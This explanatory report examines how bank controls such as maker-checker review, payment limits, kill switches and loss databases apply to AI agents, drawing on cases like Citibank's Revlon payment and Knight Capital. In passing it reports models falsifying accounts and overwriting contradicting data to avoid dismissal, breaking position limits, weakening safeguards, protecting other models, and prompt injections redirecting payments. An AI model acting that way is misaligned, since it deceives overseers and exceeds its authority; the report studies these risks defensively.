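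Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked newer models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 cases, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

The highest error correlation, 0.77, comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which three older models estimated probabilities for 568 forecasting questions. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the method produces some of the 0.77 correlation because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, even if they shared no particular misconception.

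The last column of the table applies each correlation to a maker and a checker that are both wrong on 2% of cases.

| Study | Models | Task | Average ρ | Maker's errors that the checker would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 from different developers | 568 forecasts | 0.77 | 77% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from different developers | 400 pairs of answers | 0.56 | 57% |
| Kohli | 9 from seven families | 1,000 pairs of sentences | 0.39 | 40% |
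| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, with two prompts each | 1,133 pairs of answers | 0.21 | 23% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Leading models paired with small open models | 400 pairs of answers | 0.07 | 9% |

The last column is only an illustration, because none of these experiments involved payments and the models were wrong much more often than 2% of the time. A bank would have to measure the correlation on its own invoices. Still, assuming independence would be optimistic, since every study found a positive correlation and the best models were among the most alike.

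### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

People also make correlated errors. On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It also sent them almost $894 million of its own money, which matched the full principal of the loan. Three people had approved the transaction, according to the federal judge's findings in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (Furman, 2021).

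Citibank administered the loan, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. That day some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for another one, and Revlon had agreed to pay all the lenders the interest due so far. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter a repayment of the entire loan and divert the principal to an internal account. The bank's manual required staff to enter the internal account in three fields, "front", "fund" and "principal", but the maker filled in only "principal".

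The checker and the final approver, a senior manager, looked at the transaction and, like the maker, believed that this one field was enough. Before releasing the money, the checker saw a warning that funds would leave the bank. It did not give the amount, and he expected the interest to leave, so he clicked "yes". Afterwards the maker took screenshots that listed $894 million under "Amount Paid", but he assumed the money had gone to the internal account.

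Nobody in this chain stood to gain from the mistake, and two of the three were there only to catch it. But they did not have separate information. Each request for approval came with a note that the principal was going to the internal account, and the senior manager repeated this when he approved the payment. More importantly, their errors were not independent. If three people each misread 2% of such transactions independently, all three would misread the same one about eight times in a million, but when they share the same wrong idea of how the software works, a second and third approval add almost nothing.

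They still believed this after the money had gone. The next morning, the senior manager told colleagues that Flexcube was "not working properly". He did not learn until later that day that the fields were the cause.

Lenders returned about $385 million, but a group of them refused to give back more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Furman ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it because Revlon owed them the money and they had no reason to suspect a mistake. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022 and found that Citibank was entitled to the refund, according to Courthouse News' *Citibank wins $500 million at Second Circuit*.

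### Four remedies

#### A model from another developer

Using models from a second developer protects a bank against some problems, such as a faulty update to one vendor's models, but does less to reduce shared errors. Across the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.42 for models from different developers and 0.40 for three Gemini models. Among the small open models, judges with different styles of prompt shared as many errors as judges with the same style, so telling the checker to behave like a sceptical auditor may not make its errors more independent.

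The low correlation between leading and small models looks more promising, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. The averages from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Suppose the maker is a leading model that is wrong on 8% of cases:

- A second leading model that is also wrong on 8%, with a correlation of 0.56, would miss about 60% of the maker's errors and object to 3–4% of its correct decisions.
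- A small model that is wrong on 34%, with a correlation of 0.07, would miss about 45% of the maker's errors and object to a third of its correct decisions.

The weaker checker would catch more errors, but it would also stop so many good payments that staff would soon learn to ignore its alerts.

#### Fixed rules in ordinary code

A few lines of conventional code can compare an amount with a purchase order or refuse to pay an account that is not on an approved list. The code does not read the invoice as language, so persuasive text in the invoice has no effect on it. There is also no reason to expect it to fail on the same cases as a language model. A rule that payments to lenders could not exceed the money received from the borrower would have stopped Citibank's Revlon payment, because Revlon had sent only the $7.8 million in interest and Citibank paid out about $902 million.

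That rule is easy to think of now, but the main weakness of rules is that somebody has to think of them beforehand. Anthropic's engineers keep a list of permissions that are too broad to be safe, and they expect any such list to be incomplete. Rules also can't settle questions of meaning, such as whether a consultant's invoice for "additional services" is for work the bank ordered.

People also loosen rules that slow them down. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and that many of these rules let almost anything run. A bank can limit this by giving control of the rules to a department that does not benefit from faster payments. Position limits are a similar control and need the same protection.

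#### An independent data source

The checker who had approved the Revlon mistake also discovered it. At about 9 a.m. the next day he began his routine comparison of expected and actual cash movements, and by 9:37 he had reported that the principal seemed to have left the bank. He was no more careful than the day before and still believed that the maker had filled in the fields correctly, but he was now looking at a record of where the money had gone rather than at his team's instructions to the software.

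The same principle works for agents. If an invoice gives new bank details, the checker can ask the supplier to confirm them, using contact details the bank already had. If the new details are false, the supplier's answer will contradict the invoice, even if the invoice fooled the model. The same kind of check exposed Kerviel when somebody finally asked the other bank whether his trade existed.

Independent sources have limits. Reconciliation usually happens after the money has left, so although Citibank found its mistake in a morning, it spent two years in court over it. The source may also be out of date, like the old policy that misled Guda and colleagues' agents. A second agent using the same documents would presumably have made the same mistake. The maker must also be unable to edit the source, since the models that Lu and colleagues tested sometimes overwrote raw data that contradicted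 their reports. Some decisions have no good source to check against. If a customer asks for a refund because a parcel arrived empty, the bank may have only the customer's word.

#### Human approval

People, the most obvious alternative to an AI checker, are poor at reviewing large volumes of an agent's work. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked with Claude Code and approved or rejected its commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one command awaiting approval with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's AI checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

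The testers also became less attentive over time, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. Adding them to the AI checker would have helped very little, since they caught six of the 116 commands it missed.

Anthropic sells this product and wants customers to trust the automatic checker, so the comparison deserves some caution. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, whereas a bank employee who approves a fraudulent payment may be held responsible. But ordinary users did not seem much more attentive. They approved 97% of requests, although most of those were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In sessions that Anthropic had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not asked for was also more common with human approval (6.3%) than with the AI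 checker (2.4%). That comparison is weaker because the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

The AI checker is not good enough to replace careful human review either, and Anthropic advises against using it that way where the stakes are high. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the checker let 17% through. In those cases it usually recognised that the command was dangerous, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, does not authorise the agent to delete other people's work. A bank's checker would often face this kind of question, such as whether an instruction to settle an account covers a disputed fee.

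But careful review is expensive. If a bank's agents make 10,000 payments a day and a proper check takes three minutes, the bank needs 500 hours of work a day, or more than 60 full-time staff. If rules in code settle 99% of the payments and pass on only the unusual ones, one person can check the rest in five hours. People also seem to pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests.

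The bank can test its reviewers' attention by occasionally inserting false payments and counting how many they catch, much as Anthropic did. It also has to decide what information to show them. The approvers at Citibank had only one transaction to review and were probably not tired, but the warning on the screen gave no amount. A reviewer who saw that $902 million was about to go to outside accounts would have been much more likely to stop it.

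## Which other bank controls work on agents?

Most bank controls other than maker-checker fall into two groups. Some, such as payment limits, restrict an action no matter who attempts it, and they carry over to agents with adjustments. Others, such as taking back bonuses, work because people have careers, money and freedom to lose. An agent has none of these, so the bank has to find a substitute for the control or a person to stand in for the agent.

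### Controls that restrict actions

Suppose a bank uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, compares them with purchase orders and sends the payments.

**Least privilege** means giving each user only the access that the job requires. This agent has to read invoices and purchase orders and submit payments. It does not have to edit purchase orders or change suppliers' bank details, so the bank withholds those permissions. A prompt injection that instructs the agent to replace a supplier's account number therefore fails. An agent connected to more systems can finish more work alone, but PYMNTS warned in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) that an agent with access to email, procurement and payments can undo decades of financial controls by concentrating that access in one identity. Leeson had a similar concentration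 of access at Barings.

**Limits** cap what the agent can pay. If it may pay up to €10,000 without human approval, it could pay a supplier €27,000 in three payments of €9,000, and each would pass. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the supplier may bill each delivery separately. A daily limit of €25,000 would allow the first two payments and block the third. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) describes the same pattern in an agent that buys office supplies, and argues that checking purchases one at a time could not catch it, however good the check, because no single purchase contains the evidence.

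Totals are harder to enforce than single limits:

- **Period.** If the count restarts at midnight, the agent can pay €25,000 at 23:59 and another €25,000 two minutes later. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, uses rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals instead.
- **Scope.** Five copies of the agent with separate limits could pay €125,000 a day. A supplier registered under three names could likewise receive three times its limit.
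- **Simultaneous payments.** If €10,000 remains and two copies check at the same moment, each may see enough money for an €8,000 payment. *AESP* prevents this by checking and reserving the amount in one step.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested the last problem with agents that shared a budget for using AI models. The agents overspent in all 30 trials with an ordinary counter, but never with a counter that only one agent could use at a time. Khan also documented 63 cases in which agents overran such budgets, many because an agent kept repeating a failed step. Because Khan searched for failures, the cases do not show how common such failures are. A payment agent stuck in the same kind of loop could pay one invoice many times.

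The software that enforces a limit can also be faulty. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, an agent that delegates work gives up part of its budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could hand over −$50 and end up with $150.

#### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

An agent may not follow a limit in its written instructions, because everything else the model reads also affects its output, including its targets and any text an attacker has planted. Some of the models that Ling and colleagues tested broke position limits to reach a return target. If the payment system enforces the limit, it blocks any payment above that limit, whatever the agent outputs.

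The agent must also have no permission to change the limit and no other way to pay, such as a company card. The Santander researchers' proposed controls for groups of agents depend on every important action passing through a point where software can refuse it (de la Chica Rodríguez et al.). *AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that gives an agent more freedom. However, when several policies apply to a payment, the payment needs to satisfy only one, so a forgotten emergency policy with a limit of €1 million could override the everyday one. A bank would be safer requiring a payment to satisfy all of them.

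Even a well-enforced spending limit does not control what an agent buys. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. For example, an agent authorized to buy office chairs might spend €9,000 on gift cards.

#### Before and after the payment

**Pre-payment checks**, which trading firms call pre-trade checks, run just before the money leaves. Besides the fixed rules on payees and amounts that can back up an AI checker, they should include a search for invoice numbers the bank has already paid. The checks must all use the final figures. Kurady and colleagues give an insurance example in which an applicant's past losses of $210,000 were under a $250,000 threshold, but a later document added $75,000 and nothing rechecked the total. Similarly, a supplier's delivery charge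 could raise an invoice approved at €9,000 to €12,000.

Strict checks also stop useful work. In experiments with *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents that buy online services, spending rules cut the total spent by 27%, but only 53% of requests succeeded. The system blocked the others for exceeding the budget, so they were not necessarily mistakes.

**Reconciliation** compares completed payments with outside records. It can reveal a payment that satisfied every rule but should not have happened, such as one for goods that never arrived. The bank may need to reconcile more often with agents, because an agent that makes 400 payments an hour can make more than 9,000 between nightly reconciliations.

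**A kill switch** stops the agent. The safest kind cancels the agent's credentials in the payment system, so it works even if the agent ignores instructions. The chipmaker Nvidia has moved the switch deeper into the computing equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Gives Banks a New Way to Stop AI Agents* (2026). US examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, now ask about kill switches in routine examinations, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*.

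Stopping the agent leaves work half done. If the agent has paid an invoice but not marked it as paid, whoever takes over may pay it again. The Dubai Financial Services Authority therefore treats finishing and reconciling such work as part of recovery. Before restarting the agent, the bank has to cancel or complete each queued payment and check the results against its account statement.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without an automatic stop

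Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software installation. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July, Knight installed new code on its order router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. A technician missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once activated it. Knight had also broken Power Peg in 2005 by moving the counter that tracked whether an order was complete, and had never retested the function.

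When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading.

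Knight had warnings and a limit, but neither could stop an order. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, and nobody acted on them. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a gross limit of $2 million. At the average rate, they would have passed that limit in about a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but the limit was not connected to the router, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

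The engineers tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. A bank should let staff stop an agent before they understand what is wrong with it. It should also make the agent stop automatically when it reaches a limit, because a person who needs even five minutes to decide may be far too slow.

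The SEC (2013) found that Knight had broken the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset capital limits. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically after large losses, so technology was not the obstacle. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk traded on test data by mistake, and it had fixed only that particular problem.

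The router repeated one error, so the pattern was obvious afterwards. An agent that plans its own steps might make different mistakes, so a bank can't rely on recognising a pattern, but a limit on total exposure works whether or not there is one.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings and an override button

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion. The trader had typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FSA's successor. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1, and the field the trader checked showed −58 million, about what the trader expected.

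A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Most were "soft", meaning the trader could dismiss them, and one click dismissed them all. A second pop-up gave the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Hard blocks, which traders could not override, had by then removed $248 billion of the orders. Later controls stopped or suspended most of the rest, and the trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the day. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order after 14 minutes. It lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large British banks, fined it another £33.9 million.

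The hard limit was $2 billion for each share, with no hard limit on the basket, so a basket of 349 different shares could total up to $698 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had applied a hard limit to whole baskets since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident.

An agent would probably read all 711 warnings, unlike a hurried trader. But if it has permission to override them, it could still do so to complete its task, and OpenAI's agents have already treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safeguards. For an agent, a bank should turn each warning into a hard block or send the transaction to a person.

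Staff can also leave a hard control too loose. Citigroup's system suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. An expiry date on every temporary change would deal with this for both traders and agents.

### Controls that depend on motives

#### Pay clawback

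Clawback lets a bank reclaim or cancel a bonus when the profits behind it turn out to be false or to have come from unacceptable risks. It gives traders a reason to care about losses that appear later. An agent receives no pay, and a bad score in a later review does not change how the current version behaves.

The closest equivalent is to adjust the agent's authority. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose giving agents more autonomy when they comply and less when they break rules, and argue that this aligns the agents' incentives with the rules. Reducing an agent's authority limits the damage it can do, whatever it wants. It is more doubtful as an incentive, because it works only on an agent that values autonomy, and such an agent would also have a reason to hide its violations.

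Banks can apply clawback to an agent's named human owner. A bank could hold back part of a manager's bonus until the agent's results have proved sound, and reduce it for breaches that made money as well as for losses. This is fair for decisions that the manager controls, such as the agent's limits and testing. If the bank also penalises managers for faults in a vendor's update that they could not have detected, sensible managers will refuse to own agents.

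#### Dismissal

Firing an employee removes the person and warns colleagues. Switching off an agent removes it too, if the bank suspends every copy that shares the fault. The warning has no obvious equivalent for agents, and threatening an agent may backfire. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the models that falsified accounts did so after learning that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. A bank should keep such threats out of an agent's instructions and direct them at the agent's owner, who can lose a job for ignoring alerts or skipping tests.

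#### Prosecution

The threat of prison deters fraud in a way that a fine on the bank may not. A court can't imprison an agent, and Gong emphasises that the legal principal in agent-run finance remains a person or an institution. The threat also works poorly on an agent's owner, because fraud generally requires dishonesty. If an agent hides losses without its owner's knowledge, there may be nobody to convict. An owner who told the agent to hide them would be in much the same position as any other fraudster. The bank can still be fined or sued, but its shareholders bear most of that cost.

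#### Personal accountability

Making one person answerable for an activity gives that person a reason to ask awkward questions about it. The market access rule uses this idea by requiring a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls comply. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and did not notice the drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements. Signing did not lead any of them to discover that the limits could not stop an order.

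An agent can't take responsibility in this sense, so a person has to be accountable for it. American Banker asks whether a bank could immediately name the human responsible for each agent in its critical processes, rather than a committee or department. That person also needs access to the agent's records, the power to suspend it and enough time to supervise it, since someone who nominally owns 200 agents probably can't explain what most of them do.

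#### Compulsory leave

Mandatory leave exposes frauds that, like Kerviel's, need constant attention. Agents don't take holidays, and swapping in another copy of the same model would be a poor substitute because the copy could make the same mistakes or continue from the same false records.

Instead, the bank can hand the agent's open positions to an independent reviewer. For the agent that pays suppliers, this would involve four steps:

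1. The bank suspends the agent without notice and makes its records read-only.
2. The reviewer lists unpaid invoices, queued payments and disputed items from account statements and suppliers' confirmations, without using the agent's notes.
3. The reviewer compares this list with the agent's records and investigates any differences.
4. Staff or a different system handles new invoices until the review is complete.

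A bank could do this every month, far more often than it could send a trader on leave. But the reviewer has to know the work. On the morning of Citigroup's error, the team that normally monitored such orders was on scheduled leave and had passed the job to a desk that mainly watched clients' orders. That desk escalated none of the 284 alerts about oversized orders. The agent's human owner should take compulsory leave too, because an owner whose bonus depends on an agent has a motive to hide its losses.

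#### Whistleblowing

Employees sometimes report wrongdoing that formal controls miss, and banks protect them from retaliation to encourage this. An agent has no career to protect, and a bank could have it report suspicious instructions directly to the risk department. But its reports may be wrong, and an attacker could plant text that triggers false ones. In experiments, models have also misbehaved to protect other models, so a lack of reports from an agent is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

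This duty can't pass to the owner, because the owner may be the person somebody needs to report. Replacing staff with agents also leaves fewer people who see the work and might object to it. The bank can partly make up for this by letting suppliers, customers and the vendor's engineers use its reporting channel.

### Where agents are easier to control than staff

**Records can be nearly complete.** A bank can log every document an agent opens and every command it sends, whereas investigators of a rogue trader have to reconstruct events from emails and memories. Kurady and colleagues point out that the log may omit the agent's memory or the material it retrieved, and that if one step deletes evidence, no later analysis can recover it. The bank should therefore store logs where the agent can't edit them.

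**Banks can test agents repeatedly.** A bank can give an agent thousands of past invoices before launch and again after every update, which would be impractical with employees. Even a perfect result doesn't rule out errors. If an agent makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent test invoices, a bank can use a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of tests) to estimate with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 0.1%. At 10,000 payments a day, that could still mean up to about ten wrong payments. The estimate also holds only if future invoices resemble those in the test, and fraudsters will try to submit invoices that differ.

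**Suspension can be immediate.** A manager who suspects a trader may hesitate to make an accusation, while suspending an agent harms nobody's reputation. But managers will still hesitate to suspend an agent that pays suppliers if the bank no longer has staff who can do that work. Regular practice at running the process without the agent would make it easier to suspend.

### Who owns an agent in the three lines of defence?

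The three lines need little redesign for agents. The OCC's (2026) framework for examiners lists accountability, human oversight, testing and independent challenge, all of which banks already expect of other activities. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. The table shows one way to divide responsibility for the agent that pays suppliers.

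| Line | Who | Before launch | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Head of supplier payments, as named owner, with the engineers who maintain the agent | Defines the agent's task, requests permissions and limits, tests it | Reviews results, reports losses and near misses, suspends the agent when in doubt |
| Second | Operational risk function, with model and security specialists | Challenges the tests, approves permissions and limits | Monitors totals across agents, controls any increase in limits, approves restarts |
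| Third | Internal audit | Reviews whether the approval process is sound | Tests the limits and the kill switch, inserts false invoices, compares logs with account statements |

An agent's owner should come from the business unit that benefits from it, not from the technology department. Engineers can explain why a payment failed, but the head of supplier payments decides whether the agent should handle large or disputed invoices. The vendor can't be the owner either, although the bank may be able to recover some losses from it under their contract.

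Anyone in the first or second line should be able to stop the agent, because stopping it unnecessarily usually does less harm than stopping it late. Restarting it or raising a limit should require the second line's consent, since the owner has a reason to want the agent running. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, advises banks to establish, as part of the decision to delegate, who can intervene.

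People who each own a single agent may still miss problems that arise between agents, such as when one agent enters a fraudster's account number and another sends money to that account. The bank therefore needs one person who is responsible for the whole process, from the arrival of an invoice to the final reconciliation, and who can suspend every agent involved.

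## What should a loss database for agents record?

An agent's owner has to report its losses somewhere. Large banks already keep loss databases, which they built to count money lost through people and older software. These databases show well enough what a failure cost, but not whether another copy of the same agent is about to repeat it.

### How banks record losses

For each loss event, the Basel Committee wants a bank to record the gross loss and any recoveries, such as insurance payments or the return of a misdirected transfer. The net loss is the gross loss minus the recoveries. The bank also records when the event happened, when it discovered the event and when the loss entered its accounts. An event counts towards the bank's average losses only if its net loss reaches a threshold, usually €20,000.

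Suppose the agent that mistook a credit note for an invoice made its €40,000 payment to the supplier on 3 March, and the bank noticed on 20 May, booked the loss on 30 June and paid a lawyer €2,000 to demand the money back. The gross loss is €42,000. If the supplier returns €25,000 in September, the net loss falls to €17,000 and the event drops out of the calculation. A promise to repay would not have reduced the net loss, because only money received counts as a recovery. If the same fault costs another €7,000 the following year, the bank has to add it to the same event, which then counts again at €24,000.

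These rules make sense for measuring losses, but they hide some large mistakes. Citibank mistakenly sent Revlon's lenders $894 million, but once they had repaid it, the recorded loss would have been little more than legal costs. If an agent overcharges customers by €3 million in May and the bank refunds them in June, the Committee counts no operational loss. A database meant to prevent mistakes should record gross amounts and include corrected errors.

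The Committee also requires a description of the causes, with more detail for larger losses. With agents, the size of the loss is a poor guide to how much detail to record. A €300 refund to a customer who has found a working prompt injection deserves a longer description than a €50,000 payment that a clerk mistyped.

### Pooling losses through ORX

One bank will probably have too few agent failures to learn much from, and banks are reluctant to share their failures with competitors. For ordinary losses, they have partly solved this through ORX, a non-profit association owned by its members. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion, an average of about €520,000 per event. Total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years, but the severity of technology and infrastructure failures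 nearly tripled, a change that a single bank might have mistaken for bad luck. These headline figures do not separate out losses that agents caused.

ORX says its members upload their losses anonymously every quarter and follow a common reporting standard. When the association was starting up, members could see data only for the business categories in which they had submitted their own, according to *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture*. This gave banks a reason to contribute data as well as read it. ORX also runs a separate exchange for cyber events, which has more than 30 data fields and can record non-financial harm. It would be a natural model for an exchange on agents.

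### What the public collections contain

Most of the material in the public collections of AI incidents comes from the news. Booth (2026) describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). Editors add old events along with new ones, and the latest batch included a cluster from Kosovo, so a jump in entries may only reflect what the editors have been working on. The OECD's monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September. The AIAAIC repository, which covers controversies as well as incidents, had 2,249 records in June.

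Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a smaller collection specifically for agents. The table compares it with the others.

| Collection | Source of reports | Checks | Amount lost | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORX | Member banks, on their own losses | Common reporting standard | Always | 1,292,110 events |
| AI Incident Database | Media reports | Editors link each entry to published reports | Not a main field | Numbered up to 1,618 |
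| OECD monitor | News articles, which software groups by event | AI writes summaries and labels | Not a main field | About 17,600 |
| AIAAIC | Public sources | Editors curate entries by hand | Not a main field | 2,249 |
| Agent Incident Registry | Public sources | A second person reviews every record | Too rarely known to analyse | 487 |

News reports are an unreliable basis for a loss record. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reported agent incidents and compared each with the most detailed source available. They confirmed 168 as first recorded and corrected 76, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Another seven remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted their sources. One of those two was reported under a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster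 investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

Nobody knows how many recorded AI incidents involve agents with financial authority. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* identified 695 agent incidents in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, but its definition of an agent is broad enough to include a chatbot that declared its love for a journalist. A random sample of the entries its search did not select suggests that it missed about 230 more. Kumar and colleagues meant to record which tools each agent could use, but had to enter "unknown" for all 487 records. Their sources also rarely covered the agent's authority or the money lost. Without those facts, readers can hardly distinguish an agent that drafted a bad email from one that could empty an account.

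### The missing denominator

To show how often agents fail, a loss database needs to include the number of times they acted, even if its list of failures is complete. Suppose one agent makes 12 wrong payments out of 400,000 in a month, and another makes three out of 20,000. The first agent made more errors, but its error rate is 3 per 100,000 payments, compared with 15 per 100,000 for the second.

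It is easy to read too much into incident data without a denominator. Among the registry's records of generative AI systems that took an action, real harm occurred in 8% of incidents with assistants and 54% of those with fully autonomous agents. This is weaker evidence against autonomy than it looks, because most of the records on assistants describe weaknesses that researchers found and reported before anyone was harmed. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full registry so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, the share of incidents with real harm was between 34% and 45% at every level, with no clear trend. They point out that neither set of figures gives the chance that an agent in use will cause harm.

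A bank's payment system already counts payments, so the bank should store the number and value of each agent's actions by task and version, including for months when nothing went wrong.

### Fields for an agent record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information an investigator needs to find the cause of an incident, including the exact model and system version, the instructions, the tools the agent had, and logs of what it read and did. News-based databases lack most of this information because only the firms involved have it.

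For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts on reporting attacks against agents. They separate what an agent could do from what it did, for both its tools and its autonomy, so a record would show if reviewers approved everything reflexively. They would also record whose identity the agent used and which person or agent delegated the task.

They designed their fields for attacks, but a bank should fill them in for accidents too. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, 62 had no attacker. In those cases, the agents did what the task required and overlooked an ordinary hazard, such as a test that ran on the live database. A precise description of the hazard can help prevent harm. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models the researchers tested, to 2% of runs for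 Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm still occurred in 83–98% of runs.

Banks need a few more fields because agents are fast and come in many copies:

- **Times to the minute**, for the first wrong action, the first alert, the discovery and the stop. The Basel dates would put all of Knight Capital's 45 minutes on the same day.
- **Other copies**, meaning how many agents ran on the same model, software or instructions, and whether anybody checked them.
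- **Comparable actions**, the denominator for the error rate.
- **Gains and potential losses**, so that profitable breaches and near misses have a place.

A yes-or-no attribute for agents would have a precedent, since the Basel Committee already suggests a flag for losses that stem from climate risks.

### A worked record: Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly gave away cryptocurrency worth several hundred thousand dollars. The agent did not belong to a bank, so no Basel rule applied, but its developer, Nik Pash, published an unusually detailed explanation, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, under the name pashpashpash.

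Pash gave the agent a wallet with $50,000 and an account on the social network X. Strangers created a token named after the agent and put 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, into its wallet. The agent regularly sent a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens to people who begged for money. Then its session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session, in which the agent read its old conversations and resumed its habits, but did not recover the information that it already owned 52 million tokens.

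When a user asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $320 worth of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It assumed the whole balance was the new purchase and sent all of it.

| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Principal | Nik Pash |
| Date of occurrence and discovery | 22 February 2026 |
| Event type | Execution, delivery and process management |
| Gross loss | About 52 million tokens, worth about $441,000 at the market price |
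| Recoveries | None from the recipient |
| Model and software | Model not published; an outdated version of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent |
| Instructions | Accounts differ (see below) |
| Tools | Crypto wallet, trading protocols, X account, web search, image analysis, its own files |
| Authority allowed | Free use of the wallet |
| Authority used | Transfer of all its tokens without approval |
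| Cause | The agent lost track of its holdings after a crash and did not check its balance before buying |
| Attacker | None |
| Time to detection | Not published; other users alerted Pash |
| Other copies | Unknown |
| Comparable actions | Several earlier gifts, number not published |
| Potential loss | Everything in the wallet |

The amount is the most doubtful entry. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives a figure of $441,000 but reports that the recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. Sikder's early news report, *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026), put the value at about $250,000. The tokens had also cost Pash nothing. A record for any thinly traded asset should therefore give the quantity and valuation method along with the sum. Trading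 fees generated by publicity from the mistake soon brought the wallet's balance to over $300,000, but this was new income and not a recovery, because nobody had returned anything.

Pash writes that he told the agent to be itself and have fun. SolanaFloor reports that he told it to make no mistakes and to turn $50,000 into $1 million. An investigator would want the original text of the instructions, because an agent that is trying to make money has less reason to give it away.

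The trouble started in the software around the model, so it matters less than one might expect that the model was not named. Pash believes a newer version of OpenClaw had already fixed the fault behind the crash. If the record had named only the model, investigators would have gone to the wrong supplier, and other users of the old version would not have known they were exposed.

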